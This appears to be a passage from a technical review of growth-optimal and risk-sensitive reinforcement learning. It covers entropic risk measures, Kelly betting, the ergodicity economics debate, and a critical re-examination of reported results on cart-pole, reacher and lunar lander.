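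The result for exponential utility no longer holds with discounting. Discounting multiplies a reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, which has the same effect as replacing the risk parameter $\beta$ with $\beta\gamma^t$. At $\gamma=0.99$, the agent is only 37% as risk-averse after 100 steps as at the start, so the best action in a given state depends on the time.

Many researchers therefore use a *recursive* entropic risk measure, which applies the measure separately at every step:

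$$V(s)=\max_a\left\{r(s,a)+\gamma\,\rho_\beta\big(V(s')\big)\right\}.$$

*Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) studies this objective for agents that learn from a fixed set of past data. The best policy no longer depends on time, but the result is harder to interpret because a policy's value is no longer the entropic measure of its discounted return.

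### Learning the whole distribution

In *distributional reinforcement learning*, the agent instead learns the full distribution of returns for each action. It often stores this distribution as a list of equally likely values, or quantiles, which it can use to estimate the mean, the variance, CVaR or any other measure.

According to the same theorem, however, learning the distribution of returns doesn't enlarge the set of objectives that an agent can optimize exactly. For example, choosing the action with the best CVaR in every state may not produce the policy with the best overall CVaR. Distributional methods are more useful for evaluating a given policy. Marthe and colleagues show that after $H$ steps, the average error in the stored distribution is at most $H^2\Delta/2N$, where $\Delta$ is the range of a single reward and $N$ is the number of quantiles. For 100 steps, rewards between 0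 and 1, and 1,000 quantiles, this bound is 5 points. The error in CVaR can be several times larger. In a test on a chain of 70 steps, the CVaR error grew with the square of the number of steps, as they had predicted.

Compounding makes this much harder, because the range of a single reward grows with wealth. The mean in the coin toss also depends on runs too rare to appear among the quantiles. An agent that stored the distribution of final wealth after 100 full bets as 1,000 quantiles would compute a mean of about 2,400 units instead of 13,150, according to a calculation for this report. The distribution of log wealth is much easier to store, and its mean gives the growth rate.

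### Recent algorithms

Much of the current work deals with learning entropic objectives from experience. In *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Su, Hau and colleagues (2025) developed a Q-learning algorithm for the undiscounted sum of rewards. Unlike earlier algorithms for this problem, it does not require the transition probabilities. They proved that it converges to the best policy, which chooses the same action whenever it visits the same state. The algorithm also handles the *entropic value at risk*, a related measure that takes a confidence level instead of $\beta$. They have tested it on small problems whose values fit in a table.

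The parameter $\beta$ is hard to choose because it has no everyday meaning. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (Marthe, Bounan et al., 2025) avoids the choice by calculating the best policies for all values of $\beta$ at once. The designer can then pick the policy that does best on a measure that is easier to understand, such as CVaR or the chance of falling below a threshold. The paper reports that this policy is usually close to the true optimum for that measure. With compounding returns, a designer could similarly compute the policies for many values of $\theta$ and compare their chances of losing half the starting wealth.

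Entropic objectives can require a lot of data. *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the exponential, which amplifies large returns, and uses the largest possible return in an episode as the natural scale of a problem. The same effect makes expected wealth hard to estimate in the coin toss. Over 100 full bets, the largest possible log return is 40.5, and at $\theta=1$ the exponential turns it into a factor of about $4\times10^{17}$. At $\theta=0$ there is no exponential and the problem disappears. Negative values of $\theta$ amplify losses instead, but much less when stakes are small. At the best stake for $\theta=-1$, even 100 tails in a row would count only about 166 times as much as breaking even.

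For tasks without an end, Mirza and colleagues study the average-cost version of exponential utility,

$$\Lambda_\pi=\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{1}{\alpha n}\ln\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[e^{\alpha C_n}\right],$$

where $C_n$ is the total cost of the first $n$ steps and $\alpha$ sets the risk aversion. If the cost of each step is the negative log return, minimizing $\Lambda_\pi$ is the same as maximizing the objective of Bielecki and Pliska with $\theta=-\alpha$. With $c(s,a)$ for the cost of a single step, the Bellman equation becomes multiplicative:

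$$\lambda\,q(s,a)=e^{\alpha c(s,a)}\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\min_{a'}q(s',a').$$

The unknown number $\lambda$ equals $e^{\alpha\Lambda}$ for the best policy. To find it, the algorithm repeatedly applies the right-hand side to its current estimates and rescales them to keep them from growing without bound or shrinking to zero. The rescaling factor converges to $\lambda$. A learning agent can only estimate the sum from experience, so every round adds noise. Mirza and colleagues prove that halving the error takes roughly four times as much data, and they describe their guarantees as the first of this kind for an agent that learns from one continuing run without a model.

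Their assumptions rule out the most dangerous cases. Costs must be bounded, which excludes a total loss of wealth because its log return is minus infinity. The agent must also be able to reach every state from every other under any policy, which excludes absorbing states.

In *P&L Average Risk-aware MDPs*, Wang and Delage (2025) apply the recursive approach, which assesses risk one step at a time, to endless tasks. They prove that, under certain conditions, their Q-learning algorithm converges for three classes of risk measures.

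Rojas and Lee (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Measures*, argue that the usual risk measures don't suit agents that must keep learning forever. A measure of the total return at a fixed time ignores everything that happens afterwards, and without a fixed time the agent would need infinite memory. They also reject recursive measures because, they say, these never let new observations change how risky one outcome is compared with another. But this second argument would also rule out the ordinary expected return, which is a recursive measure with the mean applied at each step. Agents that maximize expected return still revise their estimates when they see new data.

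They propose a new class, *ergodic risk measures*, and illustrate it with CVaR in average-reward problems. Despite the name, such a measure does not necessarily maximize growth. If an agent in the coin toss applied CVaR to the log return of each round, it would stake 13% of its wealth when counting the worst 95% of rounds, and nothing when counting the worst 90% or less. If it applied CVaR to the average log return over an endless run, it would stake the Kelly fraction for every value of $\alpha$, because all runs with the same stake have the same long-run growth rate, leaving no worse runs to single out.

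## Is growth maximization anything more than logarithmic utility?

In the coin toss, an agent that maximizes its growth rate makes the same bets as one that maximizes the expected logarithm of its wealth. The second kind of agent is standard in economics, where it is described by *expected utility theory*. In this theory, a *utility function* $u(W)$ expresses how much a person values wealth $W$, and the person picks the option with the highest $\mathbb{E}[u(W)]$. Daniel Bernoulli proposed the logarithm as a utility function in 1738. The shape of $u$ determines the person's attitude to risk. A person with $u(W)=\ln W$ is more cautious than one with $u(W)=W$, who cares only about mean wealth.

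Peters and his co-authors accept that the formulas can agree, but they argue that the reason to use the logarithm comes from the way wealth grows, so nobody has to specify an attitude to risk. Their critics reply that the growth argument implicitly assumes such an attitude. A designer can work out an agent's objective from its environment if Peters is right, but must also decide how much risk is acceptable if the critics are right.

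### Deriving the objective from the dynamics

*The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (Peters, 2019) argues that economists use psychology to explain choices that really depend on circumstances. "Perhaps people aren't so different, but their circumstances are," Peters writes. Peters and Adamou suggest additive dynamics for a worker who lives on wages and has no savings, and multiplicative dynamics for an investor with a lot of capital. If both maximize growth, the worker is risk-neutral and the investor is cautious, even if they have the same personality.

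Peters and Adamou's criterion is to choose the option that is almost certain to leave you richer if you wait long enough. Maximizing expected utility gives the same choices when the growth rate along a single run settles at a limit, this limit equals the expected growth rate, and the utility function is the ergodicity transformation. They offer this as an alternative to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 derivation of expected utility from rules for consistent preferences.

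Growth maximization is therefore broader than logarithmic utility. It leads to linear utility in the additive game and, if fluctuations shrink as wealth grows, to choices that economists would call risk-seeking. For the lotteries with random payment dates in *Risk Preferences in Time Lotteries*, it doesn't correspond to any utility function of wealth.

Baumann and colleagues argued in 2023 that maximizing time-average growth suits "machines devoid of a psyche". A trading program doesn't feel losses, so it seems odd to give it an objective that economists designed to describe human feelings about risk.

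Peters and Adamou also make the stronger claim that "expected utility maximisers don't maximise utility" and are certain to lose utility over time unless their utility function is the ergodicity transformation. This is true of an agent with linear utility in the coin toss, but not in general. For example, an agent with $u(W)=-1/W$ would stake about 12.5% of its wealth. Its wealth then grows by 0.47% a round in the long run, so its utility rises towards 0 with probability one, though more slowly than it would at the Kelly fraction.

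### What a growth-optimal bettor achieves

The main mathematical argument for maximizing growth is a theorem that Leo Breiman proved in 1961. It concerns a long series of independent, favourable bets on the same terms. Let $W^*_T$ be the wealth after $T$ rounds of a bettor who maximizes expected log wealth in every round. Let $W_T$ be the wealth of a rival who starts with the same amount and may use any rule based on past results. If the rival's strategy is *essentially different*, then

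$$\mathbb{P}\left(\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{W^*_T}{W_T}=\infty\right)=1 .$$

A strategy is essentially different if its shortfall in expected log growth, summed over all rounds, is infinite with probability one. A strategy that bets recklessly for 100 rounds and then copies the Kelly bettor is not essentially different, because its total shortfall stops growing. Breiman also showed that the growth-optimal strategy minimizes the expected time to reach a wealth target, in the limit of very large targets.

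*A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (Ziemba, 2016) quotes Harry Markowitz, who stated Kelly's long-run result for investment portfolios. Markowitz added that the result does not mean that someone with a finite life and bills to pay must choose the portfolio with the higher growth rate.

An exact result also holds for the coin toss over any finite number of rounds. Heads multiplies the ratio of a rival's wealth to the Kelly bettor's by $(1+0.5F)/1.125$, where $F$ is the rival's stake, and tails multiplies it by $(1-0.4F)/0.9$. These factors average 1 for every $F$. The expected ratio therefore stays at 1 whatever the rival does, and the chance that the rival ever has ten times as much as the Kelly bettor is at most 10%.

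But the Kelly bettor can take a long time to pull ahead. By this report's calculation, the Kelly bettor has a 96% chance of being richer after 100 rounds than a rival who stakes everything. Against a rival who stakes 12.5%, the chance is only 62% after 100 rounds and 80% after 1,000, and it takes about 3,500 rounds to reach 95%. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* similarly reports that the long run can be "quite long" for risky investments, such as business ventures and speculative shares, but that a moderate number of rounds is enough when risk is low.

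Beating rivals also doesn't guarantee a profit. Ziemba describes a simulation in which each bettor started with 1,000 dollars and made 700 bets, each with an expected profit of 14% of the stake. Out of 1,000 runs with Kelly stakes, 870 ended with a profit and 166 multiplied the money by more than 100, but one ended with 18 dollars. When the bettors staked half as much, 954 runs ended with a profit and the worst ended with 145 dollars, but only one multiplied the money by more than 100.

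### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson accepted Breiman's result but rejected the advice to maximize mean log wealth. In *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big though years* (1979), Samuelson concedes that someone who follows it will win "with odds that go to one". But Samuelson has different tastes for risk and sees no reason to give them up just because someone else will probably end up richer.

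Fight Finance's *Coin flip games* gives the numbers of a gamble that Samuelson used in 1971. Each dollar becomes either 2.70 or 0.30 dollars, with equal probability. Suppose a person must either put everything into this gamble every round or keep everything in cash. The gamble shrinks wealth by 10% a round in the long run, because $\sqrt{2.7\times0.3}=0.9$, so a growth maximizer keeps the cash. Now take a person with $u(W)=\sqrt W$. Each round of the gamble multiplies expected utility by

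$$\tfrac12\sqrt{2.7}+\tfrac12\sqrt{0.3}=\sqrt{1.2}.$$

This person values the gamble as much as a guaranteed gain of 20% a round, and prefers it to cash whether the game lasts one round or a million. The chance of having more than the initial wealth is only 18% after 100 rounds and keeps falling towards zero. The person knows this but still prefers the gamble because the rare gains are so large.

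The objection applies equally to people who are more cautious than a growth maximizer. In letters to Ziemba, Samuelson seemed to favour $u(W)=-1/W$ as a description of real investors. The table below, calculated for this report, shows how someone with this utility function would compare two stakes in the main coin toss, starting with 100 units and playing 1,000 rounds.

| | Stake of 25% (Kelly) | Stake of 12.5% |
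| --- | --- | --- |
| Median final wealth | 49,800 | 10,600 |
| Chance of ending ahead of the other stake | 80% | 20% |
| Guaranteed sum that this person finds equally good | 100 | 2,220 |

For the cautious person, betting the Kelly fraction is no better than not betting. Each round multiplies the expected value of $1/W$ by $\tfrac12(1/1.125+1/0.9)=1$, so expected utility doesn't improve however long the game lasts.

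Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner (2025), in *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, explain why a long horizon doesn't remove such differences. The probability of an unusual share of heads falls exponentially with the number of rounds, but the effect of that share on utility can grow exponentially too. For a cautious person who bets the Kelly fraction, the runs that matter most have about 44% heads. These runs become rarer by about 0.62% a round, but $1/W$ in them grows at about the same rate, so their weight in the average hardly changes. After 1,000 rounds, only about one run in 4,500 has that few heads, and it ends with less than 0.2 units.

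For the person with square-root utility, more than half of the expected utility after 100 rounds comes from runs with at least 75 heads. Only about one run in 3.5 million has that many. Eden and colleagues say that hoping for such luck leads to choices that "almost surely disappoint", while exaggerated fears of ruin keep cautious people from great wealth. They note that some philosophers call people fanatics if they stake everything on tiny chances of enormous rewards, but they don't say whether it is rational to give rare events so much weight.

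Ziemba, who defends Kelly betting, agrees that it maximizes expected utility only for people with logarithmic utility. Samuelson's logic is sound, because a higher chance of ending up ahead doesn't determine how much a person should value large gains or fear large losses. Still, Breiman's theorem is a reason for people with no firm view on this to choose logarithmic utility if they expect to make many similar bets.

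### Does expected utility need parallel worlds?

Peters objects that no one can experience an average over possible worlds. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that expected utility does not require anyone to. It is a number for ranking options, and a person can use it even for a choice they will make only once. The classic arguments for it start from rules for consistent choice, without reference to crowds, repetition or ergodicity. According to Doctor and colleagues, only Peters's own theory needs an assumption about ergodicity.

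This is a good defence of expected utility theory, but a weaker defence of standard reinforcement learning. Engineers seldom derive a utility function from an owner's preferences. They usually maximize the mean of whatever score the environment provides, which amounts to implicitly choosing linear utility. So Peters's warning is useful in reinforcement learning, even if economists don't need it.

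Doctor and colleagues also give an example in which the growth rate recommends a terrible choice. A person has 10,000 dollars and three rounds to play. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 in every round, which leaves a tiny fraction of a cent. Process B multiplies wealth by 10 with probability 0.9999, and otherwise by $10^{-200{,}000}$. Measured in powers of ten, the average growth per round is −3 for A and

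$$0.9999\times1-0.0001\times200{,}000\approx-19$$

for B. A growth maximizer would therefore choose A, although B has a 99.97% chance of paying 10 million dollars.

Peters had already limited the argument in *Menger 1934 revisited* (2011), which says that time averages are meaningful in practice only if the system has time to explore the relevant range of outcomes. Under process B, a disaster becomes more likely than not only after about 6,900 rounds, so three rounds are far too few. But someone then has to judge whether a real task lasts long enough. The example is equally awkward for a person with logarithmic utility, who would choose A even for a single round.

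### Is growth maximization testable?

In *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience*, Toda (2023) objects that the theory makes few falsifiable predictions. Toda grants one exception, how investors divide their money between a risky asset and a safe one. If the risky asset has an expected return of 7% and a volatility of 20%, and the safe one pays 2%, a growth maximizer borrows to put 125% of their wealth into the risky asset. A more cautious investor, with $\theta=-2$ in the family of objectives described earlier, puts in about 42%. Growth maximization is easier to refute here than the family as a whole, because it has no free parameter.

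Toda's harder question is how a growth maximizer would handle spending. Suppose a person lives for three periods, earns an income, and decides in each period how much to consume and how to invest the rest. Economists can solve this problem once they know the person's preferences. But maximizing the growth of wealth, taken literally, means never spending any of it. Peters and Adamou's theory compares ways in which wealth can grow, and their 2026 revision still doesn't include consumption.

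Logarithmic utility of consumption covers more than growth maximization because it also determines how much to spend. An investor with no other income and an unlimited horizon, who discounts each period's utility by a factor of 0.95, should spend 5% of their wealth each period and invest the rest according to the Kelly criterion. This difference also matters for machines, since a trading program may have to pay out profits and a robot uses up its battery to do useful work.

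Ford and Kay argue that psychology has to be part of any general theory of decisions under uncertainty, and that ergodicity economics fails to exclude it. In *Reply to “The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty”* (2023), Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues answer that Ford and Kay misread the theory as covering only cases with no measurable uncertainty. They say uncertainty is large where the theory applies. In a 2024 rejoinder, Ford and Kay say this reply misinterprets them and leaves their criticism unanswered.

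As the coin toss is repeated, the average growth rate becomes nearly certain while wealth becomes less predictable. At the Kelly fraction, the average growth rate over 1,000 rounds is 0.62% with a standard deviation of 0.35 percentage points, which falls to 0.035 points over 100,000 rounds. But one standard deviation of log wealth corresponds to a factor of about 34 in wealth after 1,000 rounds and more than $10^{15}$ after 100,000. A person who cares about final wealth therefore still needs an attitude to risk, however long the game.

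### Experiments with people

Peters and Adamou cite experiments as evidence. If the dynamics determine risk preferences, the same person should become more cautious when gains start to compound. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (Meder, Rabe and colleagues, 2021) tested this prediction.

Doctor and colleagues describe the design from a preliminary version of the study. Each participant received about 1,000 Danish kroner (150 dollars) at the start of each of two treatments. In each treatment, they made 312 choices between two gambles with equally likely outcomes. The outcomes added or subtracted money in one treatment and multiplied the participant's money in the other. At the end of each treatment, the experimenters picked 10 of the choices at random and applied their outcomes.

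Such choices can separate the theories. A gamble that gains 50% or loses 40% has a higher mean than one that gains 10% or loses 5%, but a growth maximizer prefers the second because it makes wealth grow by about 2.2% a round in the long run, while the first makes wealth shrink. If the amounts are instead fixed at +500 or −400 kroner and +100 or −50 kroner, the growth maximizer prefers the first gamble. Someone with linear utility prefers the first gamble in both cases.

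Meder and colleagues found that participants behaved roughly as if they had logarithmic utility when outcomes multiplied their wealth, and roughly linear utility when outcomes were added to it. They consider this change more important than the match with logarithmic utility, because a fixed utility function would not predict it.

Doctor and colleagues raise several objections:

- The analysis treated each choice as if the participant would receive its result immediately. In fact, participants received only the final amount, so expected utility theory should be applied to that amount.
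- The experimenters replaced sequences that ended below 0 or above 4,000 kroner, so the dynamics were not purely additive or multiplicative.
- People find compounding hard to assess and tend to dislike gambles they don't understand, which could also explain their greater caution.
- Economists have known for decades that people violate expected utility theory, so another violation would not overturn their field.

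The third objection is the most serious because it gives another explanation for the same shift. But it predicts only that people will be more cautious when results compound, while the growth theory also predicts how much more cautious they will be.

The payment rule is another problem, because only ten rounds counted. Without an upper limit, ten rounds of the riskier gamble in the example above would turn 1,000 kroner into about 1,630 on average, compared with 1,280 for the safer one. The riskier gamble would end ahead 38% of the time. Neither choice is clearly a mistake over so few rounds, so participants who followed the growth rule did not necessarily do what was best for them.

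Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues again exposed participants to different wealth dynamics in *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, and conclude that these transformations predict people's choices. Baumann and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that the theory predicts behaviour better than its rivals. But Oliver Hulme co-wrote both studies and Peters co-wrote the second, so a replication by researchers outside this group would be stronger evidence.

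Even a perfect experiment on people could not show which objective is right for a machine. If people bet too much when gains compound, a trading program should not be built to do the same for that reason. Human choices matter more if an agent learns its objective from them. A system that observed a person choosing between gambles whose gains add rather than compound might infer linear utility, and then take ruinous risks when it invested that person's savings.

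### What the designer still has to choose

Even if a machine has no attitude to risk, its owner does. The dynamics determine the growth-optimal policy only after the designer has chosen which quantity should grow. Suppose an owner with 10,000 units gives an agent an account of 100 to bet on the coin toss, and can top it up at any time. With the same coin and the same rule, the agent should bet 25 units to maximize the growth of the account, but all 100 to maximize the growth of the owner's total wealth, because the optimal bet would then be 2,500.

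The designer also has to choose a horizon. After ten rounds, a Kelly bettor has only a 62% chance of being ahead of a rival who bets everything, compared with 96% after 100. A result about endless play is of little use to an agent that will stop after ten bets. For a short task, the designer has to specify how the owner values the possible final outcomes, as Samuelson thought everyone should.

Finally, it matters whether the owner depends on one agent or on many. Baumann and colleagues (2026) justify the time average by saying that in medicine, finance and robotics, a single agent's performance over a long time is usually what matters. A company with a thousand agents may be in a different position. *Ergodicity* describes two players of the coin toss who bet everything on separate tosses, then pool their money and split it equally after every round. Their wealth shrinks by 0.2% a round, compared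 with about 5% for a lone player. The table below, calculated for this report, extends this to larger groups.

| Agents that pool their wealth | Growth per round if all bet everything | Best stake for each agent | Growth per round at the best stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −5.3% | 25% | 0.6% |
| 2 | −0.2% | 49% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 73% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 3.9% | 100% | 3.9% |
| 100 | 4.8% | 100% | 4.8% |

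With five or more agents, betting everything maximizes growth. Maximizing expected wealth and maximizing growth then lead to the same policy, because the group receives something close to the average over many tosses.

This works only if the agents share their wealth regularly and face separate risks. If they all bet on the same toss, they win and lose together, and each should stake 25% no matter how many agents there are. Robson, Samuelson and Steiner show in *Decision Theory and Stochastic Growth* that maximizing growth is equivalent to a form of utility maximization when each individual faces its own risk, and to choosing a growth-optimal portfolio when everyone faces the same risk.

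The delivery robot is an example outside betting. The direct route earns an average of 8.9 points per time step, compared with 4 for the safe route, but it destroys one robot in every 100 trips. If the company can replace lost robots immediately, the direct route is more profitable as long as a new robot costs less than about 4,900 points. If the company has only one robot and cannot replace it, the safe route is better over any long period. A fleet offers less protection if all its robots run the same software, because a single fault could destroy many of them at once.

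## Do these methods produce more robust agents on standard tests?

Most experiments so far involved betting games, where gains compound by design. Two papers also tested their methods on standard simulated control tasks, and both report higher scores. They present these scores as evidence of robustness, meaning that an agent keeps performing well when conditions change or it has bad luck. But nothing compounds in these tasks, so the higher scores probably come from easier learning rather than from maximizing growth.

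### The three tasks

In *cart-pole*, a pole stands on a hinge on top of a cart. At each step the agent pushes the cart left or right. The episode ends when the pole tips too far or the cart leaves its track. The agent usually earns 1 point per step, so its return is the number of steps it keeps the pole up.

In *reacher*, the agent moves a jointed robot arm so that its tip reaches a target and stays there. In *lunar lander*, it fires a spacecraft's engines to land gently on a pad. The agent gains points for approaching the pad slowly and upright, and loses points for using fuel. It also gains 100 points for a safe landing or loses 100 for a crash.

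### Reported results

In *Non-Ergodicity in Reinforcement Learning*, the preprint of their work on learned transformations, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023) compared ordinary REINFORCE with the ergodic version, which fits a new transformation to each episode. They ran each algorithm five times and then changed the task. On cart-pole, they doubled the length of the pole and extended episodes from 100 steps to 200. On reacher, they made one link of the arm 50% longer.

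Sheng and Baumann added their growth term to multi-step Q-learning and varied its weight $\lambda$. Their baseline was the same algorithm with $\lambda=0$.

| Task | Method | Test | Reported result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cart-pole | Ergodic REINFORCE | Pole length 1 instead of 0.5, 200 steps instead of 100 | Slight gain, close to the maximum of 200 |
| Reacher | Ergodic REINFORCE | Link length 1.5 instead of 1 | Large gain |
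| Lunar lander | Growth term, $N=2$ | 100 episodes | Better than the baseline at every non-zero $\lambda$ tested |
| Cart-pole | Growth term, $N=5$ | 100 episodes | Better than the baseline at most values of $\lambda$ |

Baumann and colleagues call ordinary REINFORCE "significantly worse" on cart-pole in their text, but mention only slight improvements in the caption of their plot. On reacher, ordinary REINFORCE ended up close to the minimum reward in the test.

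Five runs per method can be enough to establish a large difference, but they are much less informative about a slight one. If all five ergodic agents beat all five ordinary ones, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1 in 252.

Part of the ergodic agent's lead in the reacher test reflects better learning, since it was already ahead during training, before anyone changed the arm. Measuring robustness separately would require comparing how much each agent's score drops when the arm changes, ideally starting from equally good agents.

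### Higher averages suggest better learning

Sheng and Baumann report that their method raised the mean return as well as the median. This result favors the method but complicates its justification, because the baseline is supposed to maximize the (discounted) mean. Discounting doesn't change which policy is best on cart-pole, since keeping the pole up forever is optimal either way. If another agent gets a higher mean on the same task, the baseline has failed to maximize its own objective.

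Cart-pole returns lie between 0 and 200, so, unlike in the coin toss, a few extremely lucky runs cannot distort a sampled mean. The standard error of an average over 100 episodes is at most 10 points, so a modest number of tests is enough to measure a trained policy's average return.

Growth maximization also has very little to improve in cart-pole. Suppose one policy has a 1% chance of dropping the pole at each step and another has a 0.1% chance. Without a time limit, their episodes last 100 and 1,000 steps on average, so expected return ranks them correctly. But a policy earns nothing after the pole falls, so the time-average reward over an endless run is 0 for both.

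If the simulation instead puts the pole back up after each fall, the time average becomes useful again, but it equals the expected value. With Sheng and Baumann's reward of +1 while the pole is up and −1 when it drops, the two policies would earn 0.98 and 0.998 points per step, whether averaged across runs or over time in a single run.

Baumann and colleagues treat cart-pole's rewards as non-ergodic, but Sheng and Baumann call them "relatively ergodic".

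### What remains of a constant reward

In cart-pole, every step earns 1 point and the learned transformation is $h(R)=R$. If ergodic REINFORCE divides by the number of steps the agent survived, every episode scores 1.

REINFORCE can't learn if every episode gets the same score. Suppose the agent is equally likely to push left or right. After a push to the left, the algorithm raises the preference for left by half the score, and after a push to the right, it lowers that preference by half the score. If both episodes score 1, the updates cancel on average, leaving only noise. But the ergodic agents did learn to balance the pole, so the algorithm that Baumann and colleagues ran must have differed from this reading of their pseudocode.

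The table below, calculated for this report, gives the scores of a short and a long episode under each of several possibilities, using the paper's discount factor of 0.99.

| What the program might do | Score, 20 steps | Score, 100 steps | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Divide by the steps survived | 1 | 1 | No learning signal |
| Divide by the maximum of 100 steps | 0.2 | 1 | Undiscounted REINFORCE with smaller rewards |
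| Add up the discounted changes in $h$ | 18.2 | 63.4 | Same as ordinary REINFORCE |
| Fit $h$ to discounted returns | 20.1 | 100.5 | Almost undiscounted REINFORCE |

The last row needs some explanation. With $n$ steps to go, the discounted return is $G=(1-0.99^n)/0.01$. One more step adds $0.99^n$, which equals $1-0.01G$. The transformation divides by the size of this change, so

$$h(G)=\int_0^G\frac{du}{1-0.01u}=-100\ln(1-0.01G)\approx1.005\,n .$$

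The transformation undoes the discounting and recovers the number of remaining steps. A long episode then counts five times as much as a short one, instead of 3.5 times. That could plausibly produce a slight gain, but setting the discount factor to 1 would do the same without it.

I can't be more definite about the cause, because Baumann and colleagues say their published code covers only the transformation and the coin toss.

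### The same problem on reacher

The gain is larger on Reacher and even harder to explain. Suppose the reward at each step is minus the distance to the target, as in Baumann and colleagues' robot-arm example in the same paper. One arm hovers 0.5 units from the target and another 0.05. The learned slopes are then 2 and 20, so each step contributes −1 for both arms. Fitting a new $h$ to each episode therefore removes the difference that the agent should learn from.

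This also holds if the distance changes smoothly during the episode, because the smoothed curve follows the distance and the division cancels it. The result then depends mostly on jumps that the smoothing misses. As on cart-pole, something other than the printed procedure must have caused the agent to learn.

A transformation that stays fixed for several episodes could help on this task. If $h$ comes from an episode in which the arm slowed down near the target, $h$ is steeper there, so small corrections have a larger effect on the transformed rewards. This would be a form of *reward shaping*, changing the rewards to make a task easier to learn. Baumann and colleagues expect transformed returns to be easier to optimize.

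Another of their experiments fits this explanation. BOIL, a method for tuning the settings of learning algorithms, turns a whole learning curve into one score by giving later episodes more weight. Baumann and colleagues replaced its weighting with their transformation and tuned the learning rates and discount factors of two other algorithms. Over five training runs, the results were about as good as BOIL's on cart-pole and better on reacher. A learning rate is not a bet whose winnings compound, so any benefit here would have to come from summarizing noisy scores in a more useful way. (They also tried BOIL on the coin toss, but some returns were too large for the computer.)

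### How much does the growth term do?

In Sheng and Baumann's method, raising $\lambda$ adds the growth term and multiplies the ordinary rewards by $1-\lambda$. The reduction in ordinary rewards has a much larger effect at most settings, because the algorithm also multiplies the growth term by $1-\gamma^N$, which is small.

The table below, calculated for this report with $\gamma=0.99$, shows how much of a window's score comes from the growth term. The cart-pole window has five balanced steps, and the lunar lander window ends in a crash with a 100-point penalty.

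| $\lambda$ | Ordinary rewards multiplied by | Growth share, cart-pole | Growth share, lunar lander crash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.15% | 0.02% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 11% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

So at $\lambda=0.5$, the lunar lander agent is effectively an ordinary agent with its rewards halved. Halving the rewards can change how well a neural network learns, because smaller rewards lead to smaller errors and smaller updates, but it doesn't change which policy is best. An improvement at every $\lambda$ is therefore weak evidence for the growth term. At small $\lambda$ the two algorithms are nearly identical, so any large difference between them there must have some other cause.

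One candidate is whether the windows overlap. Sheng and Baumann write that they varied only $\lambda$, but the baseline uses overlapping windows, while the new method uses separate ones on lunar lander. Separate windows change how often the agent updates its estimates and which data it uses.

On cart-pole the agent stores its Q-values in a table. If the table starts at zero, halving all rewards halves every entry and leaves the agent's choices unchanged, so any difference in performance must come from the small growth term or chance. Sheng and Baumann don't say how many agents they trained at each setting, and a single unlucky baseline can make a whole range of settings look good. If ten values of $\lambda$ and the baseline were all equally good, the baseline would score below at least eight of the ten by chance in 27% of experiments.

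### Squashed rewards

At $\lambda=1$ the agent learns only from the $N$th root of each window's total. The root compresses large rewards, much like the signed square root used by Pohlen and colleagues and the symlog used in DreamerV3. The table, also calculated for this report, compares how much a total of 100 points counts relative to a total of 1 point.

| Treatment | 100 points relative to 1 point |
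| --- | --- |
| None | 100 |
| Signed square root ($N=2$) | 10 |
| Symlog | 6.7 |
| Fifth root ($N=5$) | 2.5 |
| Clipping to between −1 and 1 | 1 |

On lunar lander, such compression lowers the relative penalty for a crash. A crash cancels 50 windows worth 2 points each without compression, but only about 7 with the square root. If an agent trained this way crashes less often, the likely reason is steadier learning, since its objective penalizes crashes less heavily.

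The evidence from cart-pole with $N=5$ is mixed. A window of five balanced steps has a total reward of 5, whose fifth root is 1.38. If the pole drops on the fifth step, the total falls to 3 and the root to 1.25. The agent therefore gets a weaker early warning from the root, which falls by 10%, than from the total, which falls by 40%.

Geometric means can improve learning for similar reasons in other settings where no wealth compounds. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* changes GRPO, an algorithm for training language models, so that it maximizes the geometric mean of the rewards for individual tokens (words or parts of words) instead of their arithmetic mean. The paper's reason is that the geometric mean is less sensitive to outliers. The values 1, 1, 1 and 16, for example, have an arithmetic mean of 4.75 but a geometric mean of 2. On several mathematical benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter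 model trained this way solved up to 4.1% more problems on its first attempt than one trained with GRPO.

### Missing comparisons

REINFORCE makes very noisy updates, and practitioners usually reduce the noise by subtracting an average from the scores. Beating the plain version, especially on a task where it ends near the minimum, doesn't show that a new objective is needed. A few inexpensive comparisons would narrow down the cause:

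- Ordinary REINFORCE without discounting, with scores divided by the episode length, and with an average subtracted from them.
- Multi-step Q-learning with rewards multiplied by $1-\lambda$, no growth term, and the same windows as the new method.
- The same Q-learning algorithm with symlog or the square root in place of the growth term.
- Agents that train on poles and arms of many different lengths, which is a more direct way to prepare for a changed body.
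- The risk-sensitive version of REINFORCE that Noorani and Baras published in 2021, which Baumann and colleagues cite.

I expect the first two to account for a good part of the gains, though the reacher result might hold even after correcting for them. It would also help if other groups repeated the experiments, since Baumann co-wrote both papers.

There is also little evidence from harder tasks. In their 2026 overview, Baumann and colleagues say that researchers have applied the three methods it covers only to relatively simple environments, and that extending them will take significant work. The published tests of Verbruggen and colleagues' method, which uses longer training games, are gambles.

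### A test in which gains compound

Testing on more control tasks of the same kind wouldn't settle the question. A better test would use two closely matched tasks, one in which expected return and growth favour different behaviour and one in which they favour the same behaviour.

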